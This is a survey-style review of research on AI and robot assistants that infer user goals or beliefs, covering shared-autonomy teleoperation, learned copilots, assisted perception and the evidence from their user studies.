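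### When the user can say what they want

People often tell a helper only part of what they want and expect it to work out the rest. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) used both the user's instructions and actions to infer the user's goal. In their main game, the user wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or open doors. If the user asks for a red key and there are three, the assistant can look at where the user is heading and choose the key that opens the door on that route.

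The user model is noisy-rational, with a change. The user plans for both players and chooses a pair of actions, one for each, with

P(user's action, assistant's action) ∝ exp(−beta × expected cost of reaching the goal)

and sometimes says part of the plan aloud. A language model estimates how likely the user's words are under each plan. Instead of fixing beta, the assistant starts with probabilities over its possible values and updates them along with the goal.

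The assistant also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of the user's goal. If it had stood still so far and treated this as part of the user's plan, it would conclude that the user wants something that requires no help, and would go on standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the assistant's beliefs only on what the user does and says.

| Evidence used in the gem game | Probability given to the true goal | Cost to the simulated user |
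|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.46 |

The last row is ordinary noisy-rational goal inference. With four gems, guessing would give 0.25, so the user's actions alone revealed very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote many of the problems to be ambiguous without the instruction, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. The result still shows that a one-sentence instruction can help more than a better model of the user's errors.

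One hundred people from Prolific watched recorded problems, guessed the user's goal and said how the assistant should help. Their average judgments correlated with the assistant's at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The assistant helped only a simulated user, so this was not a live test of assistance. The agreement suggests that the assistant interprets instructions sensibly, but the observers didn't have to deal with its mistakes, such as fetching another key when it chose the wrong one.

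*GOMA* (2024) put 12 live participants in VirtualHome with assistants that could exchange messages with them. After each task, participants rated whether the assistant was helpful, whether it understood their goal, and whether it communicated more than necessary. Separate questions are useful because an assistant can understand the goal and still take up the user's time with messages.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) uses live participants to check the simulation. In a shopping task, some people from Prolific played the assistant, to provide a standard for the AI models. Others played the user, so that the researchers could compare their behaviour with the simulated user's. No one took part in both studies. Comparing live and simulated users is a cheaper way to find out where a simulated user goes wrong than testing every assistant with live users.

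### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant could also avoid goal inference altogether and try to give the user more control over what happens next. Researchers call this control empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase it. The assistant learns to predict future situations twice, once knowing the user's latest action and once without it. Its reward is approximately

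log [P(future | both players' actions) / P(future | assistant's action only)]

which is high when the user's action made a difference to what happened.

Suppose a user faces two doors and is equally likely to try either. If both are unlocked, the user's choice decides which room they enter. Knowing the choice raises the probability of that room from 0.5 to 1, so the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If one door is locked and the user always ends up in the other room, knowing the choice doesn't change the probability, so the reward is zero. The assistant therefore learns to unlock the door, even though it doesn't know which room the user wants.

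An assistant that never settles on a goal avoids an important weakness of noisy-rational assistants, which can infer the wrong goal when a user repeats the same mistake. However, it also can't favour the options that matter to the user. Unlocking ten doors may give a user more control, but someone who wants to enter a particular room would rather have that door unlocked first.

Puig and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea in their household tasks. The helper drew 20 goals at random and did whichever small job was useful for the most goals. This sped up the simulated user only a little, and they concluded that effective help requires goal inference. But their version only looks for common steps and does not measure how much the user's actions affect the future, so it is a weak test of empowerment. They also left it out of the live experiment.

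*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to programming assistants based on language models. Its training data consisted of about 4,000 examples from solutions to competition problems. On a coding benchmark where another language model played the programmer, the empowerment-trained assistants led to more correct solutions at the first attempt than any of the alternatives. Programming suits this approach because much of the typing is routine whatever the programmer intends, so an assistant can save effort before it knows the goal. But tests with a simulated programmer can't show whether real programmers feel more in control or how much time they spend checking the suggestions.

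## Teleoperation experiments that infer the user's goal

In teleoperation, a person steers a machine from a distance. Robot arms are hard to steer this way because an arm can move in more ways than a joystick can. A user with a two-axis joystick has to keep switching between modes, each of which controls only some of the arm's movements.

Shared autonomy makes teleoperation easier by letting an assistant add to the user's commands or change them. The assistant has to infer which object the user is reaching for, often with a noisy-rational user model. The user and the assistant control the same robot hand, whereas in the house-building game they placed blocks separately. If the assistant guesses wrong, it pulls the hand away from where the user is steering.

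### Blending toward one goal

A common method, predict-then-blend, picks the most probable goal and works out the command that would move the hand there. The robot then carries out a mixture of the two commands:

(1 − w) × user's command + w × assistant's command

The weight w increases with the assistant's confidence. One measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, or zero if that is negative, where d is the hand's distance from the nearest target and D is a cut-off distance. If D is 20 centimetres, the assistant does nothing until the hand is within 20 centimetres of a target, and its confidence reaches 0.5 at 10 centimetres.

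Help can therefore come late. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of assistant in a task where people used a robot arm to pick up bites of food. On average, the assistant took 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to help, and it helped only 31% of the time.

Blending can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If the user steers left around a glass and the assistant steers right around it, the averaged command steers the robot into the glass.

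### Helping before the goal is clear

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed an alternative that chooses actions using the probabilities of all the goals. If every object on the table is in front of the hand, the assistant can move the hand forward without knowing which one the user wants.

The probabilities come from a noisy-rational model written in terms of costs instead of rewards:

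P(inputs | goal) ∝ exp(−total cost of the inputs for that goal)

The scale of the costs takes the place of beta. In the simplified version that runs on the robot, each input multiplies a goal's score by exp(−waste), where the waste is the extra cost of starting with that input instead of the best one. Suppose a cup and a block are equally likely to be the goal, and the user pushes the joystick three times. If each push wastes nothing for the cup and 0.5 for the block, the probability of the cup rises to 0.82.

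Javdani and colleagues wrote the cost function themselves. Each step costs the same amount while the robot's hand is far from the object, and progressively less as it gets closer, because they had noticed that users move quickly at first and slow down to line up the hand. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant, theirs infers the goal only from the user's behaviour, not from its own.

Choosing the best command is harder. An ideal assistant would consider how each command affects what it can learn from the user's later inputs, but this takes too much computation. Hindsight optimisation avoids the problem by assuming that the assistant will learn the goal at the very next step. The expected cost of a command is then a simple average:

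expected cost = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of the command followed by the best route to that goal

When the hand is far from the objects, the assistant pulls it toward each object in proportion to that object's probability. Suppose one unit of movement toward the cup takes the hand 0.8 forward and 0.6 left, and one unit toward the block takes it 0.8 forward and 0.6 right. If the two are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel and the assistant moves the hand 0.8 forward. If the cup has a probability of 0.8, the assistant moves the hand 0.8 forward and 0.36 left. If the hand is directly between the objects and they are equally likely, the pulls cancel completely and the assistant adds no movement.

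An assistant that expects to learn the goal at the next step never moves the hand just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user gives inputs continuously, and they expect people would find being tested frustrating. To keep the calculation fast, they also assume that the user will stop giving inputs and the robot will finish the task. The assistant therefore uses the noisy-rational model only to estimate the goal probabilities, not to predict what the user will do next.

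### Faster grasping, but mixed ratings

Javdani and colleagues compared this all-goals assistant with a blending assistant in a study of 10 people. All had experience in robotics, but none had used the system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood on a table. Participants moved the arm with two joysticks and closed its hand with a button. After practice, they picked up each object once with each assistant. Half used the blending assistant first.

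Participants were faster with the all-goals assistant (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and gave less joystick input (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021). The time saved was greatest in the trials that took longest with blending. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because a random delay in a blending trial increases both that trial's time and the apparent saving.

Participants' ratings, however, leaned toward the blending assistant. When asked if they would like to use each assistant, they gave blending an average of 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and all-goals 4.1. When asked which they preferred, with 1 for blending, 4 for neutral and 7 for all-goals, they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, and 10 participants may have been too few to detect a moderate preference in either direction.

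Participants recognised that the all-goals assistant was faster, but felt more in control with blending. One complained of "feeling it has a mind of it's own". Another disliked the all-goals assistant at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

The recorded inputs show that some participants who preferred the all-goals assistant let it do most of the task and corrected it only when necessary. One never gave input along one of the three directions of movement, because the assistant always moved toward all the objects in that direction. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the all-goals assistant. Javdani and colleagues show the inputs of one such participant, who still picked up the object faster with the all-goals assistant than with blending.

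Both assistants used the same noisy-rational model to infer the goal, so the study compares two ways of acting on the inferred goal rather than two user models. It also had no unassisted condition. Participants steered the arm without assistance only during practice, with no objects on the table.

The later feeding experiment suggests that preferences depend on the task. Javdani and colleagues again found that people finished faster and used the joystick less with the all-goals assistant than with blending, but this time they also preferred it. Participants said the most useful help came at the start, when the assistant turned the fork and brought it close to all the bites. This was the slowest part of the task to do by hand, and it was the same for every bite. In a repeat of the simpler grasping task, people had no significant preference. The feeding experiment also included direct control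 and full autonomy, but the paper's main claims are about the comparison with blending.

The all-goals method can also guide a robot that works beside a person. In a gift-wrapping task, the user wrapped one box while the robot stamped another. Users spent less time waiting and less time in collision with this robot than with one that first predicted a single goal. Results for total time were mixed, because the single-goal robot could use a better motion planner once its confidence in a goal was high.

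### Users who respond to the assistance

Javdani and colleagues state that their model assumes users choose their inputs as if there were no assistance. Participants who let the robot do most of the work clearly did not behave this way, nor did those who resisted its help.

Users' corrections to the assistant's motion can bias the goal inference. Suppose a user wants an object straight ahead, but the assistant drifts right because two other objects are there. The user pushes left to cancel the drift. The model treats this push as if the user were steering alone, so it raises the probability of anything on the left. The error is systematic because the user will push left for as long as the drift continues.

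Another problem is that the all-goals assistant leaves its probabilities unchanged when the user lets go of the joystick. If the user can see that the hand is heading for the right object, letting go is a sign of agreement, but the assistant doesn't use it.

A better model would need to include what the user thinks the assistant is doing, as Yu and colleagues' belief-aware agent did in a game. For shared control, Javdani and colleagues cite a method by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues for estimating how willing each user is to change goals in response to the robot, but note that it takes too much computation when movements are continuous.

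### Showing users what the robot has inferred

An assistant can also tell users what it has inferred. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) tested whether telling them changes how they steer.

In an online study, 25 people watched animations of a robot arm starting to move among three objects. They then chose whether to steer it toward the green one or let it continue. Each person saw five arrangements of the objects twice, once with the robot's probability for each object displayed and once without. They were more willing to let the robot continue when they could see the probabilities (t(24) = 4.271, p < 0.005).

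Ten other people steered a real robot arm with a gamepad, using Javdani and colleagues' method throughout. They gave less input when a screen showed the probabilities (t(29) = 2.986, p < 0.005) and preferred having the display. The t-test on input treated the 30 pairs of trials as independent, although each person contributed three, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people with the display intervene more when the robot is wrong and let go more when it is right. However, they report tests only of the overall tendency to let go and total input, neither of which measures whether people let go at the right times. A display that made users trust a wrong guess could also reduce their input.

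They then changed the noisy-rational model to allow for the display. In the usual version, the cost of an input for a given goal is

change in distance to the goal + size of the input

The new version multiplies the second term, the penalty on effort, by the probability shown on the screen for that goal. When the screen shows a low probability for the user's goal, the penalty is smaller, so the model predicts that the user will push harder.

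Suppose the screen gives object A a probability of 0.9 and object B 0.1. The user makes two pushes of size 1, each of which brings the hand one unit closer to B and leaves its distance from A unchanged. With a beta of 1, the robot's probability for B changes as follows:

| Pushes toward B | Usual model | Model that allows for the display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.23 | 0.40 |
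| Two | 0.45 | 0.69 |

After two pushes, the new model gives B the higher probability, while the usual model still gives it to A. A push toward A would count for less than usual, because a user who agrees with the screen has little reason to push. When the user lets go, the probabilities still don't change, because zero input has zero cost for every goal, but the robot gradually takes more of the control.

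Hoegerman and colleagues tested the new method with 12 people in three kitchen tasks, such as bringing a spoon or fork to a plate. They compared it with the earlier method, both with and without the display. Participants gave significantly less input with the new method in every task. They also rated it higher for control, help, prediction and adaptation.

This is close to a live test of whether a noisy-rational model works better when it includes what the user knows about the assistant. But the new method also changed how the robot shares control, and a robot that takes over when the user lets go will reduce user input even if its inferences are no better. The paper reports one test of input for each task but doesn't say whether the comparison was with the display or without it. The study again had no unassisted condition.

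### Learning to help without a user model

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) trained an assistant that needs neither a list of goals nor a model of the user. A neural network receives the machine's state and the user's latest command, and learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. Part of the reward is for things that any user would want, such as flying steadily, and part depends on whether the attempt succeeded.

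The assistant, called a copilot, takes the action closest to the user's command among those that are good enough. If it always took the best action, it could keep overruling users, who could then no longer see what their commands did and correct them. A tolerance setting sets the minimum for a good enough action. If the best action is worth 10, the user's 7 and the worst 0, a tolerance of 0.6 allows any action worth at least 4, so the user's command goes through. At a tolerance of 0.2, the minimum is 8, so the copilot replaces the user's command.

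The main live study used Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot couldn't see the flags. After 20 practice rounds, twelve people each played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, in varying order. Every participant succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. Participants using the copilot also succeeded more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. In informal feedback, participants said the copilot was good at preventing crashes but was inconsistent and slowed the descent too much.

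In a smaller study, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing an object known only to them. They rarely reached the pad alone, but succeeded more often and crashed less with the copilot. They typically adapted well to the assistance, turning the camera toward the object first and then letting the copilot fly to the pad.

Unlike the grasping experiments, these studies compare people using a copilot with the same people working alone. No participant used a copilot with a noisy-rational model, so the studies don't show that learning works better than noisy-rational inference.

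Reddy and colleagues did make that comparison, with a simulated pilot that played well but reacted slowly, repeating its previous action 85% of the time. A copilot that inferred the goal by assuming a noisy-rational pilot did better than both one that learned to predict the goal from recordings and one that used the raw commands. The pilot was close enough to optimal for the noisy-rational model to identify the landing site accurately. Reddy and colleagues recommend using such a model when it is approximately right.

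Another simulated pilot fired the side engines toward the landing site but never used the main engine. It landed 46% of the time with a copilot trained for it, 10% with one trained for a pilot that made random mistakes, and never with one trained for the slow pilot. So a copilot that works well with one kind of error may fail with another.

Other learned copilots have also done well with live users. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), participants compared a copilot with a placebo without knowing which was which, and all of them favoured the copilot in Lunar Lander. Their preference can't have come just from being told they had help. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) reports that users rated a copilot above unassisted control on all five survey qualities, in both Lunar Lander and a related task. These results differ from the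 mixed ratings in the grasping study, perhaps because unassisted players often crash and can easily see the benefit of help.

### Intervening less often

If users dislike losing control, an assistant could try to overrule them as rarely as possible. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) tested two ways to do this. One limits the assistant to a fixed number of interventions per game. The other reduces the assistant's reward each time it changes the user's action.

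The penalty worked better than the fixed limit. In a Super Mario game, the copilot earned close to the best possible reward while changing only 21% of the player's actions. The fixed limit did badly with a slow pilot in Lunar Lander because that pilot's games lasted longer and so needed more interventions.

But all the players in these experiments were programs. Tan and colleagues treat a low number of interventions as a sign of a good user experience, without testing this with people. The feeding experiment is evidence against a simple link between fewer interventions and a better experience, since people preferred the assistant that helped from the start to the one that waited. A few interventions that push the hand the wrong way may bother a user more than constant help in the right direction.

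### Learning the belief and the assistance together

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) present BRACE, a system that combines a noisy-rational user model with learned assistance, in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*. They first fitted the user model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals, which gave a beta of 10. On 194 other movements, the fitted model identified the goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% at the halfway point.

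A neural network then sets how much control the assistant takes, using all the goal probabilities and the positions of nearby obstacles. Training also adjusts the goal inference based on the results of this assistance. The inference can therefore get better at the distinctions that matter most for steering, even if it doesn't become more accurate overall.

Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor around obstacles to a target. Each tried the task with no assistance, with an amount of help they set themselves, and with three other methods: BRACE, Reddy and colleagues' method, and IDA, which intervenes only when it estimates that its own action is better than the user's.

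| Assistance | Targets reached | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| Set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| Reddy and colleagues' method | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

Participants did better with each of the four kinds of assistance than they did alone. They did best with BRACE, which is good evidence that an assistant with a noisy-rational model can help people a great deal when they understand the controls and steer toward visible targets. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the user model, because BRACE also differed from the other methods in its training and in how it shared control. Participants also did not try BRACE without joint training, in which the goal inference continues to learn with the assistance. In separate tests, success was 94.9% with joint training and 81.5% when the goal inference stayed fixed.

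Participants also rated BRACE highest overall, though a few still preferred to work alone. The screen showed the goal BRACE had inferred and how much it was helping. This display may explain some of the high ratings, since Hoegerman and colleagues found that people prefer to see what the robot has inferred.

Farhadi and colleagues argue that an assistant should take less control when it is less sure of the goal. BRACE's average share of control rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 later. Their proof assumes that more assistance benefits the true goal more than the average goal. When the same movement helps with every goal, uncertainty is not a reason to assist less. Turning the fork in the feeding experiment was such a movement, so the finding that early help was the most useful there need not conflict with their argument.

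### Who took part

Researchers often justify assistive arms as a way to help people with motor impairments, but the participants in these live studies were mostly young or already familiar with robots.

| Live study | People | Unassisted condition | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues, grasping | 10 | No | All experienced in robotics |
| Hoegerman and colleagues, first arm study | 10 | No | University community |
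| Hoegerman and colleagues, kitchen tasks | 12 | No | University community, 10 of whom had used robots |
| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 12 | Yes | Average age 24 |
| Reddy and colleagues, drone | 4 | Yes | Average age 23 |
| Farhadi and colleagues, cursor | 12 | Yes | Screened for neurological diseases that affect movement |

None of these six studies reports results for people with motor impairments, but Javdani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues (2012) in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot. Those users preferred more control. Their completion times were indistinguishable between the levels of assistance, so this preference did not slow them down, whereas some participants in the grasping study preferred the slower assistant.

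Results from users without motor impairments may understate or overstate how much the assistant helps people who have them. Someone who finds every joystick movement tiring may value a reduction in input more than a student does. But if an impairment makes a person's hand pull to one side, a noisy-rational model will treat each pull as evidence that the person wants an object on that side, so its errors would be greatest for some of the people who most need help.

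The six studies also don't report following anyone over repeated sessions. Over weeks of use, people might grow tired of correcting the assistant or learn to rely on it, as one participant in the grasping study began to. Farhadi and colleagues suggest future work on adapting to individual users over time, including users with different motor impairments.

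## Experiments with users who misunderstand the machine

The teleoperation assistants infer goals by assuming that users know what their commands will do, but new users often don't. Someone who underestimates a robot arm's inertia will keep overshooting the cup they want, and a standard assistant will treat each overshoot as evidence that they want something beyond the cup.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues treat users' errors as reasonable choices based on a wrong idea of how the machine works. The assistant estimates that idea from users' actions and uses it to correct their commands.

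### The noisy-rational rule with a wrong belief

Researchers call the rules that determine what each action does the dynamics. The real dynamics belong to the machine, and the internal dynamics are what the user believes about it. Reddy and colleagues keep the exponential choice rule but calculate the value of each action from the internal dynamics:

P(a | s, goal, belief) ∝ exp(Q(s, a; goal, belief))

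Q(s, a; goal, belief) = expected value of [reward + γ × V(next state)]

The expectation is over the next states that the user believes could follow. V is the value of a state, the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all the actions available there, and γ discounts later rewards. As in Javdani and colleagues' model, there is no separate beta.

Suppose a player landing a spacecraft can fire the engine or wait. Under the real gravity, firing is worth 2 more than waiting, so the noisy-rational rule predicts that the player will wait 12% of the time. A player who thinks gravity is weaker might consider waiting worth 1 more, and would then wait 73% of the time. If the player waits four times in a row with these values unchanged, that sequence is about 1,400 times as probable under the mistaken belief as under the correct one.

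### Estimating the belief from known tasks

The estimation has four steps:

1. People attempt tasks whose goals the researchers know, and a program records their actions.
2. The program proposes a belief about the dynamics.
3. For each task, it works out how valuable each action would seem to someone with that belief.
4. It calculates how probable the recorded actions are under the choice rule, then adjusts the belief to make them more probable.

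Repeating the third step for every possible belief would take too long in a complex game. Reddy and colleagues therefore estimate the values and the belief together. For each task, a neural network estimates the action values, and training minimises

−(sum of log P(recorded action)) + (ρ/2) × (sum of squared inconsistencies)

An inconsistency is the difference between the network's value for an action and the value that the proposed belief implies. The constant ρ sets how much these differences count. Each task has its own network, but all tasks share one belief.

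The goals have to be known because a wrong belief can look like a different goal, as with the inverted controls. In simulation, Reddy and colleagues compared their method, which first learns the belief from known tasks, with one that estimated rewards and dynamics together. The combined method did better than random but much worse than theirs.

Recordings of one known task are still not enough. If the target is always the same, the program can fit a user's actions by assuming the user believes that whatever they press takes them straight to that target. This assumption would be useless for any other target.

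Observing several tasks also reveals more about how the user thinks the controls work. Suppose a user has mixed up four arrow keys, so there are 24 ways to match keys with directions. If the target is straight above and the user presses left, the program can infer which key they think means up, which leaves six possibilities. A target to the right leaves two, and a target in a third direction leaves one, if the user makes no slips. In simulations on a 7 by 7 grid, the estimates became more accurate as the number of targets increased. They were also more accurate when the simulated user mixed up the keys the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied across the grid.

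Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the possible beliefs. In this version, users can be wrong about which action produces an effect, but can't expect an effect that no action produces. This helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed results when it varied.

### Producing the effect the user expected

Once it has a belief, the assistant reads the user's command, predicts what the user expects to happen next, and chooses the action whose real effect is closest to that expectation. Reddy and colleagues measure similarity with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different.

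Suppose a player leaves the engine off because they expect the spacecraft to fall one metre in the next moment. It would actually fall three metres with the engine off and one metre with it on. The assistant turns the engine on, so the spacecraft falls one metre, as the player expected.

The assistant needs known goals only for training. When helping a user, it infers only where the user expects to be a moment later, so it can't commit to the wrong landing site. But if it infers this incorrectly, it will alter good commands.

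### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the game from the copilot study. The game had nine possible landing sites and six actions. After 9 to 18 practice games, each participant played 45 games alone and 45 with assistance. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice would not favour either.

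Some participants therefore started with assistance, before the researchers had any unassisted games from them. For each new participant, the researchers used a belief fitted to the unassisted games of all earlier participants. They later fitted a belief to each participant's own games and confirmed that it was the same. The study tested a correction for a shared misunderstanding, so it does not show whether the method can adapt to individual differences.

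To find what participants believed about the game's physics, the researchers drew 100 random versions of it, which differed in seven settings such as engine power. Game speed had by far the most influence. Participants' actions made more sense for a slower game than the real one, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers show this better fit in a chart but don't report a significance test or check it on games left out of the fitting. Fitting the speed to the recordings almost guarantees some improvement, so a test on new games would be stronger evidence.

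With assistance, participants landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). The paper shows the rates themselves only in charts. Participants also rated their agreement with statements about each condition, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement:

| Statement | Alone | With assistance | Significant difference? |
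|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 | Yes |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 | Yes |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 | Yes |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 | Yes |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 | No |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 | Yes |

Even with assistance, the average participant did not agree that they had avoided crashing, so the game remained hard. Although the assistant changed their commands, participants felt that it carried out their intentions better. In the grasping study, by contrast, participants felt less in control with the assistant that helped them finish faster.

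### What the landing study supports

If this assistant assumed that users understood the controls perfectly, it would never change a command, because the user's own action would always have the effect the user expected. The unassisted condition therefore also shows how the assistant would perform under that standard assumption. The study did not include an assistant that infers the landing site from the real dynamics, as the usual noisy-rational method would.

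The results support repairing the noisy-rational assumption more than abandoning it, because only the belief used to calculate the values changed. The study didn't include a learned human model without the exponential rule, so it can't show that the rule was necessary.

It is less certain that the correction worked because it captured what people believed. The assisted spacecraft moved 30% more slowly on average, and participants switched between actions more often, making 84 per minute instead of 18. A slower, steadier spacecraft would probably help any player. An assistant that only slowed the spacecraft, without modeling beliefs, would have been a useful comparison.

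People may also know the real physics but be unable to plan with it quickly enough. Reddy and colleagues suggest that they might plan with a simpler model instead. Similarly, someone who reacts late could play as if the game were slower. The same assistance might help people in all these cases, but explaining the physics would help only those who misunderstand it.

### When users improve with practice

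The method assumes that the user's belief stays the same. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for people who have practised with a machine but still find it unintuitive. But if someone learns quickly, a correction that helped at first can become harmful. If an assistant swaps left and right for a confused user, and the user then works out the controls, every correct press will move the machine the wrong way.

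Assistance might also prevent learning. When the machine does what users wrongly expect, they see no errors that would correct their belief. Participants may have rated their understanding of the game's physics higher partly because the assisted spacecraft behaved more as they expected. Researchers would need to test participants without assistance, before and after a period of assistance, to find out whether they had learned anything.

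Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, address the assumption directly by estimating how beliefs change:

next belief = f(initial belief, everything the user has seen and done so far)

Tian and colleagues represent f with a neural network and fit it to recordings of people learning a task. They assume that at each step the user makes noisy-rational choices based on their current belief. To make the calculation practical, they treat the machine's movements as linear and the user's costs as quadratic, which gives a direct formula for the user's best action under any belief.

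The robot can then use f to predict how its movements will affect what the user learns. Tian and colleagues reward it for reducing the error in the user's belief and penalize it for changing the user's commands. In simulations, the robot usually intervened a lot at first and stopped once the user understood the controls. One simulated user learned only from large surprises, so the robot had to keep intervening.

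In the live study, 12 people provided recordings and 10 others tested the result. They guided a robot arm around four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam. Software made the arm lag in one direction, and participants had to discover this. Each participant used one version of the arm with the teaching robot and another without it, in random order.

The teaching robot exaggerated the lag at the start to make it easier to notice. Participants' own commands were closer to optimal with this robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But they didn't notice a difference in their performance (p = 0.689) or in how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest the sessions were too short.

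In the teaching condition, the robot contributed half of every movement, so the study doesn't show how well participants would have steered once it stopped. Tian and colleagues warn that if people break the noisy-rational rule, for example by planning only a short way ahead, the network may attribute this to a false belief. The robot could then try to correct a misunderstanding that the user doesn't have.

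### Changing what the user sees

An assistant can also change the information users act on and leave their commands alone. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) use this approach for people who misjudge the current situation. The assistant estimates the situation itself, predicts what the user would conclude from each possible display, and shows the one that should lead the user to the same estimate.

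For example, if a user perceives every tilt as half its real size, the assistant can display a spacecraft's 10-degree tilt as 20 degrees. The user then perceives 10 degrees and can respond correctly. The assistant can do this without information about the user's goal.

Twelve people tried the method in four tasks:

| Task | Source of difficulty | What the assistant showed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Only one new row of pixels appeared at a time | The most informative rows first |
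| Driving a car in a video game | The picture repeatedly froze for a quarter of a second | A prediction of the current picture |
| Finding a target on a grid | The user's map left out some objects | A nearby object that helped the user find their position on the map |
| Keeping a spacecraft level | People tended to miss small tilts | An exaggerated tilt indicator |

Participants did better with assistance than without it in all four tasks. They drove better (F(1,11) = 41.01, p < 0.001), reached the grid target faster (F(1,11) = 18.02, p < 0.01) and kept the spacecraft more level (F(1,11) = 6.30, p < 0.05). The advantage over simpler help could be small. Participants identified 74.2% of digits correctly with the chosen rows and 71.7% when the rows appeared in random order.

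Knowing about a problem doesn't always help people correct for it. In the driving task, participants could tell that the picture was delayed, but they still steered as if it were current. With assistance, their average agreement that they could keep the car on the road rose from 1.67 to 3.75 out of 7.

The grid task is especially useful because it compares two user models and an unassisted condition. One assistant assumed that participants knew where every object was, so it often mentioned objects missing from their map. Participants rated its guidance 5.50 for helpfulness on average, compared with 6.00 for the unassisted condition, but the difference was not significant. The other assistant learned from earlier games that participants ignored the missing objects. It mentioned more useful ones and averaged 6.92. Because it needed those earlier games, participants always used it last, so practice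 may account for some of its advantage.

In the spacecraft task, participants also always played without assistance first. Reddy and colleagues argue that practice was not the main cause of the improvement, because performance was fairly constant during unassisted play and improved sharply when assistance began. But participants may have improved because the exaggerated indicator was easier to see. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure participants' beliefs, so they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvements. In a separate navigation test, they could read a simulated user's beliefs directly, and the typical probability it gave to its true position rose from about 0.18 to 0.49.

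Learning could also make an altered display misleading. If users learned to read the tilt indicator accurately, the exaggerated version would make them overcorrect. Reddy and colleagues assume that users' interpretation of the display doesn't change, although they say adaptation tended to improve performance in practice.

### Commands the user did not mean to give

Some users know which command they need but have trouble producing it. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied this with a sip-and-puff device, which people control by breathing through a straw. Hard and soft sips and puffs give four commands. Two move the robot and two switch modes, so a puff that is slightly too weak can do something very different from what the user meant.

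Their model separates three sources of a wrong command. The user may choose a poor action, forget which breath produces it, or produce the wrong breath. The assistant estimates the intended action with

P(action | measured breath) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | action)

where the sum covers all the breaths that the user could have intended.

Suppose a hard puff changes mode and a soft puff moves the robot. The user produces a soft puff 20% of the time when trying for a hard one, and 90% when trying for a soft one. If the task makes a mode change 90% likely, a measured soft puff has a 67% chance of being a failed hard one. If both actions were equally likely, that chance would be only 18%. The assistant's inference therefore depends as much on its knowledge of the task as on its knowledge of the user's puffs.

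Gopinath and colleagues measured each participant's errors in short tests. In one test, the screen showed an action and the participant chose the breath for it. In another, the screen named a breath and the participant tried to produce it. The researchers therefore did not have to infer from ordinary use whether someone was confused or had slipped. The internal-dynamics method could mistake a repeated breathing error for a false belief about the controls.

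Ten participants then moved a simulated robot along set paths, with 12 trials in each of three conditions: no assistance, an assistant that blocked commands it inferred were unintended, and an assistant that replaced those commands with the ones it inferred the user intended. Both assistants intervened only when their confidence was high enough.

Participants were fastest with the assistant that replaced commands, and they also completed more trials, reported a lower workload and preferred it overall. They were slower with the assistant that blocked commands than with no assistance, because they had to work out the right command when they could otherwise have kept switching modes until they reached the right one. They still felt that blocking made them more efficient than working alone, so people can rate an assistant as efficient even when it slows them down.

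Both assistants inferred the intended command in the same way, so the difference comes only from how they responded. An assistant can recognise an error and still make the user worse off. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that blocking may help with training because it forces people to learn the right command, but they did not test how well participants performed afterwards.
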